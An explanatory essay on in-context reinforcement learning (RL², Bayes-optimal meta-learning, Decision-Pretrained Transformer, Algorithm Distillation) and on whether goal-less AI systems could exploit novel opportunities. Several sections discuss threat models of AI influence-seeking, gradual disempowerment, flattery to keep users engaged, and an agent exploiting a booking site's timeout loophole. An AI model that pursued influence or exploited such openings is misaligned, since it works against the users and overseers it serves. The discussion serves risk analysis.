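# In-context learning and the exploitation of unseen opportunities by AI systems without fixed goals

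## Why does it matter whether a system without goals can exploit something new?

In-context learning is when an AI system gets better at a task by using information available to it while it works, with no lasting change to the system itself. For example, a language model does this when it sees two English words paired with their French translations and then translates a third. Agents that play games or use websites can also learn this way, doing better on their fifth attempt at an unfamiliar task than on their first. Developers value this ability because nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet.

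The ability also matters to a dispute about the risks of AI. Many accounts of how AI systems could gain power over human affairs begin with a system that has a goal and works out that power would help achieve it. In other accounts, power could build up without any system aiming at it, because training, customers and markets keep behaviour that gets results, and some of that behaviour also brings the system money, access or continued use. But behaviour kept in this way worked in past circumstances, and gaining power in the real world would often depend on circumstances without precedent. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a system could exploit something new without a fixed goal, meaning an outcome that it pursues across contexts whatever its instructions.

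### Learning with frozen weights

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action, based on what the agent observes. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), choosing an action usually takes one forward pass through the network, while learning usually takes a backward pass as well, which calculates how to change each weight. Developers commonly freeze the weights when they stop training and put the network to use.

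A frozen network can still behave differently from one moment to the next, because its context differs. The context is everything the network can condition on while it acts: past observations, actions, rewards and text. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a compact notation for this:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = U\big(C_t, (s_t, a_t, r_t)\big)$$

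At each step *t*, the agent observes the state *s*, takes the action *a* and receives the reward *r*. *C* is the record of all earlier steps, empty at the start, and *U* adds the latest step to it. The weights, θ, stay fixed, so any improvement between the first step and the hundredth must come through the record. Improvement that comes from the results of the agent's own actions, such as rewards or success and failure, is called in-context reinforcement learning.

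Two kinds of learning thus happen on different timescales. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls them the outer loop, in which training changes the network's weights over many contexts, and the inner loop, in which the network adapts within a single context. Meta-reinforcement learning is one way to use an outer loop to produce an inner one. It trains a single policy by reward on many tasks so that the policy learns to adapt to each new one.

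Suppose an agent has to book a flight on a website it has never visited. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to separate two difficulties. The first is a mismatch of names, because the agent's training makes it likely to click a button called "Search", but the button on this site reads "Go". The second is a mismatch of cause and effect. Clicking "Go" opens a box asking the user to confirm a date, instead of the list of flights the agent had planned for, and an agent that does not know about the box cannot plan past it.

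Chen and colleagues built a separate remedy for each problem. For the names, they added a small vector to the network's final hidden layer and adjusted it by one gradient step at every turn to make words on the page more probable. They reset the vector to zero before the next task. The original weights stayed fixed, but this is still learning by adjusting numbers inside the network. For the date box, they used the context. Before any customer's request arrived, a model explored the site in invented roles, such as a first-time user who searches without choosing a date, and recorded what each action did. A second model removed the trivial findings, and the remaining rules went into the agent's context as ordinary sentences, so deleting those sentences would remove the skill.

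With such rules in context, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 23% of the tasks that span several sites in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, compared with 2% without them. There are only 48 such tasks, so successes rose from about one to about eleven. Chen and colleagues tested a model that is old by the standards of late 2026, and it still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks with the rules. But the result shows that a few sentences about discovered causes and effects can supply knowledge that the model's training did not.

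An agent does no harm by finding out about a date box, but the same exploration might reveal that the site releases a reserved seat at a discount whenever the payment page times out. That would be an opening, meaning an available course of action that did not occur in training and would raise some rewarded or selected quantity.

### Influence by way of selection

In *What failure looks like*, a much-cited post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2019) suggested that selection could produce systems that gather influence. The first part of the post is about pursuing things that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes when the public wanted less crime. The second part is about influence-seeking patterns, meaning behaviour that tends to gain or keep power, resources or continued use. Christiano's examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

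Machine learning tries out an enormous number of policies and keeps those that score well on a training objective. In the second part, Christiano argues that once the policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will score well too, because scoring well is how a policy gains influence. Developers then cannot use the score alone to tell it apart from a policy that simply does what they wanted. Christiano said he did not know how often training would find such policies. The problem is more likely because many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. However, training changes policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to score well.

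In the comments, a reader, John_Maxwell, brought up a boat-racing program that circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race properly. He asked why, if influence were a good means to the program's goal, the boat did not race correctly to win its supervisors' trust. Christiano replied that he worried mainly about influence-seeking arising inside a system "by virtue of selection within that process" and, at the lowest level, by chance. He was less worried about influence-seeking as a means to a specified goal.

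This claim is about where influence-seeking comes from. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes patterns that "want" to expand their influence. About four years later, another reader suspected the argument of being circular, and Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run, reasons that a good training score will help it get them, and so survives training. That policy clearly has a fixed goal. Christiano's argument does not require anyone to specify the goal, but he does not argue in the post that influence-seeking could arise without a fixed goal.

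Christiano's story does depend on novelty, though. He expected the irrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems would stop behaving as intended because controlling the aftermath would now gain them more influence. No training data contain that moment. Richard Ngo, who reread the post looking for examples of influence-seeking agents, found its description of the breakdown too vague to work out what the systems would be doing, and he became less confident in the scenario. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking patterns may need more computation than straightforward ones, so pressure to reduce computation would suppress some of them.

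Kulveit later helped to develop an argument that assumes even less about AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, and customers who earn wages; governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines become cheaper and better at the work, firms that replace their staff and governments that automate their armies gain an advantage over those that do not. Each replacement gives the institution less reason to look after people, and the money and power it gains help to loosen the rules elsewhere. This argument does not depend on what an AI system wants. Every system can follow its local instructions while institutions drift away from serving people, and Kulveit and colleagues state that no deliberate scheme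 or power grab is necessary. The ability to adapt matters because they claim that AI systems may follow a society's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, since a system that can adjust to a new regulation or market can follow an incentive into situations that its developers never considered. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that they share. If progress stopped, machines would not go on to replace people at work that the machines still did badly.

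### A repertoire or an ability to adapt

An obvious objection to all accounts that rely on selection is that selection keeps only behaviour that worked in past situations. A system made up of such behaviour has only a fixed set of responses. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, so near a lit road they crawl to the road. Similarly, an AI system whose influence-seeking is merely the result of selection should fail to exploit a new opportunity, because nothing in it recognises the opportunity as a way to gain influence.

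Donald Hobson made a version of this objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He imagined a trial-and-error learner controlling a city's traffic lights. It would discover that cars driving in circles do not count as part of a jam, but it would not break into the next city's traffic system, because that lies outside its "preset policy space". It would also have to provoke several public outcries before it learned to avoid them, and people would shut it down or modify it in the meantime. The argument is persuasive for the learner Hobson described, which learns slowly and only from its own failures.

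There is also a technical reason to take the objection seriously. Early systems for in-context reinforcement learning coped only with tasks similar to those in training, and Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that the network works out which training task the present one most resembles, then acts as if it were that task. Its performance would still improve as evidence accumulated, so from outside it would look like learning. Their survey says that newer systems generalise better, but lists the reason as an open problem. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the only plausible explanation for improvement with frozen weights on quite different tasks is a reinforcement learning process inside the forward pass. Improvement alone is not enough to show this, because better matching to a familiar task would also produce it,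 so the claim depends on how different the new tasks are from those in training.

The reply to the objection is that a way of learning can itself be among the things that training selects. If so, what survives is no longer a list of responses, and the past sets a looser limit on what the system can do. For this reply to support the worry about influence, four premises have to hold:

1. Training can produce a general ability to adapt in context.
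2. That ability reaches situations absent from training.
3. The ability needs no fixed goal.
4. Selection can turn the ability towards influence.

The first premise uses the word "can" because, as Lampinen and colleagues stress, exposure to tasks in which context helps does not guarantee an ability that generalises; a model that can simply memorise its tasks often fails to develop one.

The booking agent offers some evidence on the third premise, because it takes its purpose from a customer's request and would serve the opposite request equally well an hour later. Training may still give a system a fixed goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training reinforces widely applicable cognitive patterns in more circumstances, and that a single goal that applies everywhere is such a pattern.

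*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) directly challenges the fourth premise. It argues that natural selection made animals selfish and competitive because their own survival and offspring were at stake, whereas AI systems are selected for usefulness, which favours submissiveness and flattery over any wish to dominate. This is a fair objection to crude analogies with evolution, but it weakens the premise less, because the premise does not require a wish to dominate. Flattery can keep people using a system, and continued use is a form of influence. Christiano also expected influence-seeking systems to begin by being useful and looking harmless.

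Kulveit and colleagues give an example of a pattern that spread without having spreading as a goal. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models take on the character. The harm was slight. The case only partly supports the fourth premise, because it involves no adaptation to anything new. The behavioral selection model, which predicts an AI system's behaviour from the patterns that training and deployment preserve, gives a more systematic account.

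### Three degrees of novelty

The second premise has no single answer, because "absent from training" covers at least three distances, and the answer differs for each.

A new instance is another example of a kind of task the system trained on. For example, an agent that has practised on hundreds of airline sites might encounter another with the usual steps but different labels. Even very simple networks can succeed in such cases. Lampinen and colleagues describe a model trained to store a list of numbers and reproduce it after a delay, which can then do the same with lists it has never seen. This is real in-context learning, but someone who holds the repertoire view can readily accept it.

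A new combination puts familiar parts together in a new way. For example, an agent that can book flights, read a calendar and file expense claims may have to move a flight so that the claim falls in the next financial year. The evidence that models can handle such combinations is more mixed. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports that language models do recombine what they have learned in controlled settings, but that recent studies suggest they often fail at realistic web tasks that require systematic composition across several pages or sites. Some of the best results come from building recombination into the system. In *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), a scout writes a short manual for an unfamiliar interface, and a second component uses it to blend ready-made network add-ons from a bank, with no training on the new site. Small web agents using this method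 did better on unseen domains than agents relying on in-context learning.

A new mechanism is a kind of cause and effect that was absent from training. For example, an agent trained only on prices that did not depend on other customers might encounter a site where the fare depends on what other customers' agents are doing at that moment. Neither matching to the nearest task nor recombining known parts is enough here, and the agent has to discover the relation by acting and observing the results. This is the hardest of the three to test in language models, because they are trained on so much text that an experimenter can seldom be sure a mechanism was missing from it.

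How new an opportunity is depends on both the system and the situation. Hobson's traffic controller has experience only of lights and cars, so it would need a new mechanism to break into the next city's computers. A language model that has read thousands of accounts of computer intrusions and has a network connection would need at most a new combination of things it has already learned.

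## How can a network with frozen weights learn within an episode?

A network with frozen weights can learn if training has given it weights that turn a record of past results into better choices. Two groups published nearly the same method for producing such weights in November 2016. *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, used a slow learning algorithm to train a network that then learned new tasks quickly by itself. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, called the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning.

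### Training a network to adapt

Both groups trained recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The weights determine how each new input changes the hidden state, so it can store information about a task from earlier inputs while the weights stay the same.

In one of Duan and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only through images. Each search for the target was one trial. The maze and the target stayed the same for several trials, which together made up an episode. The procedure has five steps:

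1. Draw a task at random from a chosen distribution, such as one maze out of many, and clear the network's memory.
2. At every step, give the network its current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of a trial. The network then chooses its next action.
3. When a trial ends, begin another on the same task and leave the memory as it is.
4. After a batch of episodes, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights so that the total reward per episode rises.
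5. When training is complete, freeze the weights and test the network on freshly drawn tasks.

If *h* stands for the whole history of the episode so far, including the current observation, the policy is π(a | h), the probability of action *a* given that history. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize the expected total reward, averaged over the training tasks:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,m}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right]$$

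Here 𝒟 is the distribution that supplies the tasks *m*, and *T* is the number of steps in the whole episode. (Duan and colleagues also gave later rewards less weight.)

Because the task changes between episodes, no fixed sequence of actions does well everywhere, and the network has to use its history to identify the current task. The total reward also covers every trial in the episode, so a long search that lowers the reward in the first trial can lead to a higher total. In the maze, each step subtracted 0.04 and reaching the target added 1, so an agent that had found the target once could do better in later trials by walking straight to it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the path from RL² to DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent, points out that the need to explore is implicit in this objective.

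Duan and colleagues tested their trained network on bandit problems. A bandit has several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability, and the player tries to collect as much reward as possible in a fixed number of pulls. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the network collected 6.7 on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classic method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

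Wang and colleagues built a bandit task in which exploring meant giving up immediate reward. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms, which varied between episodes, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gave only 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. But pulling the eleventh arm first and the best arm thereafter gives an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, whereas trying the other arms one by one until finding the 5 gives 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the best arm for the rest of the episode.

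The strategy the network learns can also differ in kind from the algorithm that trains it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each of two opening moves led to its usual second stage 75% of the time and to the other move's stage 25% of the time, and only one stage gave good rewards. Suppose a move leads to its less likely stage and is rewarded there. A learner that only repeats rewarded moves will make the same move again, but one that takes the odds into account will switch, because the other move leads to that stage more often. The trained network switched, even though the training algorithm kept no model of these odds. Wang and colleagues warned that this pattern of choices could be interpreted in other ways.

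In a task adapted from an experiment with monkeys, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode. A successfully trained network always chose the right picture from the second trial onwards, even though neither picture had appeared in training. But only 43% of training runs reached the highest level of performance, even with the better of two designs and the best settings.

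The basic design, a recurrent network, still works well. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared it with more specialised methods and found that it did best of all when combined with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

### Why the best policy behaves like a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence arrives. It then raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the evidence well. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) explains why meta-training leads to this behaviour without anyone programming it.

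Suppose training uses two slot machines equally often. On machine A, the left arm pays 90% of the time and the right arm 10%. On machine B, the odds are reversed. The network pulls the left arm and wins. Nine in ten training episodes that begin this way are on machine A. Training favours the behaviour that earns the most across those episodes, which is to act as though machine A were 90% likely. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, but here it comes from how often each machine appears in the training data.

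The same reasoning applies to any history. The probability of a task after history *h* is proportional to how common the task was in training, multiplied by how well it predicts the results so far:

$$P(m \mid h) \;\propto\; \mathcal{D}(m)\; P(\text{results in } h \mid m,\ \text{actions in } h)$$

The agent's own actions are not evidence about the task, because the agent chose them without knowing which task it had. The value of an action is then an average over the tasks that remain possible:

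$$Q(h,a) = \sum_m P(m \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward from now on} \mid m, h, a\right]$$

The best policy takes the action with the highest *Q*, assuming the agent will also choose well later in the episode. This policy is called Bayes-optimal, and its prior is the training distribution 𝒟.

Training builds the answers into the network's weights, so the network does not have to do the calculations when it is in use. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so a perfect predictor needs to store only these two counts. They trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses, and its hidden state moved through a grid of positions that closely resembled a table of the counts.

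Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, likewise proposed that the hidden state works as a belief about which task the agent is in, and several illustrative experiments supported this idea.

According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the result holds only if the network is expressive enough to represent the best policy and training finds the best weights available. Ortega and colleagues themselves described the second condition as very strong.

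*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, which were simple enough to have a known optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The researchers also compared what the two kinds of agent held in memory. A Bayes-optimal agent could closely reproduce the networks' computations, but the reverse was not always true. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that the networks had kept needless distinctions, such as the order of heads and tails. They also stressed that in more complex tasks training may never reach the best policy, and that the strategies it finds instead need further study.

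### Exploration with two pulls left

A small example shows how this calculation leads to exploration. A machine has two arms, and at the start every probability of paying is equally likely for each arm. The player has tried arm 1 twice, with one success and one failure, and has never tried arm 2. The player has two pulls left, and each success pays 1.

The coin formula gives the chance that an arm will pay next as its successes plus one, divided by its tries plus two. This chance is (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5 for Arm 1 and (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 0.5 for Arm 2. A player who considered only the next pull would have no reason to prefer either.

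The difference appears on the last pull, because the player can choose it after seeing the result of the pull before.

| First pull | Result (each has probability 0.5) | New chance for that arm | Best last pull | Value of last pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | Success | 3/5 = 0.6 | Arm 1 | 0.6 |
| Arm 1 | Failure | 2/5 = 0.4 | Arm 2 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | Success | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | Arm 2 | 0.667 |
| Arm 2 | Failure | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | Arm 1 | 0.5 |

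The expected total for each first pull is the 0.5 from that pull plus the average value of the last one:

$$\text{Arm 1 first: } 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 1.05$$

$$\text{Arm 2 first: } 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) \approx 1.083$$

The untried arm, arm 2, is the better choice because one result changes its estimate more than it would change arm 1's, and the player can go back to arm 1 after a failure. A player who had to fix both pulls in advance would expect 1.00 whichever arms they picked, so the whole gain comes from making the last choice depend on earlier results.

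The calculation includes no bonus for curiosity or information. A network that maximized total reward over many such machines would pull arm 2 here because that earns more on average.

### Learning from correct answers

Networks can also learn to adapt in this way without being trained by reward. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict correct answers. They called it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT).

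For each training example, the researchers drew a task, a record of actions and rewards in that task, and a situation from the same task. The record could come from random behaviour, but they labelled the situation with the action that the best policy for the task would take, which they could work out because they knew the task. The transformer learned to predict this label from the record and the situation.

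At test time nobody supplies labels. The record starts empty, so the transformer spreads its predictions over many actions. The agent samples an action according to the predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record and repeats. As evidence accumulates, the predictions concentrate on the actions that are probably best. The agent therefore explores most when the record holds little evidence, although nobody trained it to explore. On bandits with five arms, it matched standard exploration algorithms designed by experts.

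Lee and colleagues also tested DPT in a 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal that gave a reward only while the agent stood on it. They gave DPT records of random wandering for 20 goals held out of training. The wandering had earned an average of 1.1, and DPT earned an average of 61.5. When DPT had to gather its own experience, it found the goals faster on average than Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on the learning histories of another algorithm, and it ended with a higher score than RL². In a different version of the room, DPT used demonstrations of the two tasks in its training data to work out a path for a third task, combining familiar parts in a new way.

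In theory, DPT carries out posterior sampling: it picks one possible task at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if that task were the real one. The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly and that the actions in the training records depended only on what had already happened in the task. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a modified form of training.

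Posterior sampling explores, but it is not Bayes-optimal. With two pulls left on the machine above, each arm is equally likely to be the better one, so posterior sampling tries arm 2 only half the time. It also keeps exploring on the last pull, when new information is no longer useful. Its expected total is about 1.02, compared with 1.083 for the best policy.

The practical drawback of DPT is that training requires knowing the best actions. Lee and colleagues found that they could instead use an ordinary reinforcement learning agent's actions as labels, with only a slight loss in performance. They left open how best to use such imperfect data.

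### What the prior leaves out

DPT belongs to a wider family of methods that *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) analyses in a single framework, which also begins with a prior over environments. Because of this dependence on a prior, the theorem guarantees nothing about tasks with zero weight in 𝒟. Reward from such a task does not count towards *J*, so two policies that differ only in histories that the task alone can produce will get the same score, however badly one of them would do.

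Lee and colleagues' analysis also shows how the guarantee weakens before it disappears. They bounded DPT's regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its task. For tasks with *S* states and *A* actions, and for *K* trials of *H* steps each, the expected regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}\right), \qquad \text{where } \frac{\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}(m)}{\mathcal{D}(m)} \le C \text{ for every task } m$$

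The Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. If a task is 100 times as common in use as it was in training, then *C* is at least 100 and the bound is at least 100 times as loose as with *C* = 1. If a task occurs in use but has zero weight in training, no finite *C* exists and the bound does not apply.

A task can have weight in the prior even if the network never trained on that exact task. A network trained on machines with random odds may never have seen an arm that pays 61.3% of the time, but the training distribution covers it. The guarantee therefore applies to many new instances, but not to an opportunity that depends on a new mechanism.

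A network may do well or badly outside the guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained some networks only on two-armed machines whose odds added up to 100%, which hurt the networks' performance on machines with independent arms. A Bayesian learner with the same prior would also go wrong. If arm 1 seemed to pay 60% of the time, it would conclude that arm 2 paid 40% and might never find out that arm 2 paid 90%.

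But on machines with odds of 40% and 60%, networks trained only on odds of 25% and 75% did at least about as well as networks trained on 40% and 60%. The theorem did not predict this success, because the networks' prior gave the new machines no weight. They probably succeeded because both kinds of machine have the same best strategy, which is to count each win on an arm as evidence for that arm and each loss as evidence for the other, then pull the arm with more evidence. So a network's performance on a task outside its prior depends on the rule it has learned, and many different rules can score equally well in training.

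Agents are not automatically cautious either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew how uncertain to be, so a lack of knowledge does not make it more careful. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that, in simple decision experiments, made agents sensitive to gaps in their knowledge.

A task that changes partway through an episode causes similar trouble. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, note that once-useful context can then become stale or misleading. Suppose an arm has paid on 50 of 60 pulls and then stops paying. A learner that assumes fixed odds would need 40 straight failures to lower its estimate for that arm to 0.5, the estimate for an untried arm. Training can correct this if it includes such changes. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on machines whose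 odds shifted at different speeds, it adjusted its learning speed to suit each machine.

### A learning algorithm inside one attention layer

The Bayesian account describes how the best policy behaves, but not what computation produces that behaviour. A network might recognise which familiar task it is in, a hypothesis that Moeini and colleagues reported. It might instead run a general learning algorithm that needs no list of tasks. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that even a very small transformer can run such an algorithm.

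Their main example is SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method. SARSA estimates the value of action *a* in state *s* as **w** · **φ**(s, a), where **φ** is a list of numbers describing the state and action and **w** is a list of adjustable numbers. After *n* steps of experience, it updates **w** as follows:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \delta_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i, \qquad \delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_{i+1} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$$

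The error in the agent's expectations, δ, is the reward just received plus the value the agent now expects, minus the value it expected before. The constant α scales the update, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

Liang and Lai showed that one attention layer can perform this whole update. The input has one column for each step of experience, containing the reward and the features before and after the step. A final column holds **w**. With the right weights, comparing the final column with each of the others produces exactly δ for that step. The layer then multiplies each δ by the features of its step, averages the results and adds the average to **w**. A similar construction works for actor-critic, a method that adjusts a policy and a value estimate together, if the input includes some precomputed quantities.

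They also proved that training can find the right weights, but only under restrictive assumptions:

- The layer uses linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in most transformers.
- Training teaches the layer to copy SARSA's own updates, and starts from weights already close to a correct solution.
- The weights change smoothly, as if in infinitely small steps.
- The features and rewards are bounded, and the training tasks are varied enough for errors in the weights to show up as errors in the output.

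Liang and Lai trained the layer on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, its results closely followed SARSA's. The layer also matched SARSA on a cliff-walking task, which had a different structure from the training tasks.

This is good evidence that in-context learning need not be limited to recognising familiar tasks, because the SARSA update does not refer to the training tasks. But the layer only outputs a new **w**, and a separate program has to turn **w** into actions, collect more experience and assemble the next input. And because Liang and Lai trained the layer to copy SARSA, their result does not show that training by reward or on text would teach a network the same algorithm.

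### Reward as a training signal and as an input

Meta-reinforcement learning uses reward in two ways. The outer loop uses it to change the weights during training. The network also receives reward as part of its history at every step, so reward continues to affect its choices after training ends. When Wang and colleagues removed reward from the network's inputs in their bandit experiments, performance fell to chance.

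A system can use reward as a training signal or as an input without using it as both. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may train on rewards but never receive them as inputs. DPT is trained to predict the best action rather than to maximize reward, but it uses the rewards in its context to choose actions. Liang and Lai's transformer also receives rewards as inputs, while its training signal comes from a teacher.

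The difference matters if the reported reward is not the one the developers intended. Suppose a network has trained on two-armed machines with random odds, and after its weights are frozen, a tester reports every win as a loss and every loss as a win. The network then receives the same inputs as it would on a machine with the opposite odds, so it will tend to settle on the arm that loses more often. Its behaviour follows the reported reward, but this does not settle whether it has a goal.

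## Is it general learning or a narrow rule for familiar tasks?

Liang and Lai trained their transformer to copy a general learning algorithm, so it runs one. When a network learns to adapt in some other way, its rising scores may instead come from a narrow rule that works only because every task in the test has the same form. A network with such a rule could not exploit an opportunity that took a different form. The best-known argument over which explanation is right concerns a 2022 experiment.

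### Copying another agent's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer at DeepMind to imitate the whole course of another agent's learning. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and record everything it observes, does and receives, from its first clumsy trials to its last skilled ones.
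2. Train a transformer to predict the next action in these records, using a stretch of the record that covers several trials.
3. Freeze the transformer, place it in a held-out task with an empty context, and let it act on its own predictions. The results of its actions become its context.

The training objective is plain imitation. For task *n*, with *o* for an observation and *h* for the history before it, the transformer minimizes

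$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

This formula has no term for maximizing reward. But the recorded agents improved over time, so a transformer that predicts their actions well has to output actions slightly better than the ones in its context. At test time, those better actions enter the context, and the next predictions can improve on them.

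In most of the tests, the agent had to find something it couldn't see. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. One cell is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. Each trial lasts 20 steps and starts from the centre, and the goal stays in the same cell from trial to trial. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives the reward only once per trial. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each of which can be in any of 81 cells, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent sees images of a three-dimensional pool and must find a hidden platform that can be anywhere in it.

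The frozen transformer improved from trial to trial in all of these environments. In the dark rooms, it matched RL² by the end, which Laskin and colleagues had trained for a billion steps as an approximate upper bound. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL². On Key-to-Door, it was nearly optimal even though fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks had appeared in training.

The main baseline, expert distillation, used the same kind of transformer and the same long context, but its training records showed only agents that had already mastered their tasks. Its scores stayed flat or fell in Dark Room, the harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze. Laskin and colleagues thought this was because an agent in a new room first has to explore, and the expert records contained no exploration to imitate.

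Laskin and colleagues also tried a ten-armed bandit in which the good arm was odd-numbered in 95% of training tasks and even-numbered in 95% of test tasks. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² handled the change less well. The good arm had been even-numbered in 5% of training tasks, so the test made such tasks 19 times as common but introduced no new kind of task. The researchers nevertheless called the test tasks out of distribution.

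### A rule that solves every room

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued soon afterwards that most of this required very little learning. The 81 tasks in Dark Room are identical except for the position of the goal. The agent can wander until its context contains one success, then solve the task by returning to where that success ended. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, with a few refinements such as searching a different part of the room after a trial that found nothing. If such a rule would also produce high scores in Dark Room, those scores cannot show that a network has a general learning algorithm.

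Marks also explained expert distillation's failure differently. Every trial in the expert records ends in success, so the transformer can't learn from them to behave differently after a failure. It probably picks a goal position from its training data and keeps returning there, however often it goes unrewarded. On this account, the comparison shows that a network needs examples of failure before it can respond to failure. A transformer with Marks's rule would beat expert distillation, just as a general learner would.

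Several of the other results fit the rule equally well. Laskin and colleagues found that improvement first appeared when the context was about one trial long and that near-optimal learning needed two to four trials, which is about as much context as an agent needs if it only has to remember its last success. They also began some tests with a record of a half-trained agent in the context. Expert distillation stayed at roughly that agent's level, while Algorithm Distillation improved until it was nearly optimal. It improved faster when the record was better, which fits the rule because a better record is more likely to contain a success to return to.

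Key-to-Door needs a slightly longer rule, which is to go where the first reward came and then where the second came. Watermaze demands much more skill, because the agent has to recognise places from coloured patterns on the walls. But that skill could be stored in the weights, so that the agent again has to learn only a location from its context.

Marks said he could change his mind if a transformer trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take this as strong evidence that training had produced a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general learning algorithm. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for options scoring high on an objective represented inside it. The Key-to-Door results do not meet this standard, because the transformer in that experiment had trained on other key-and-door tasks.

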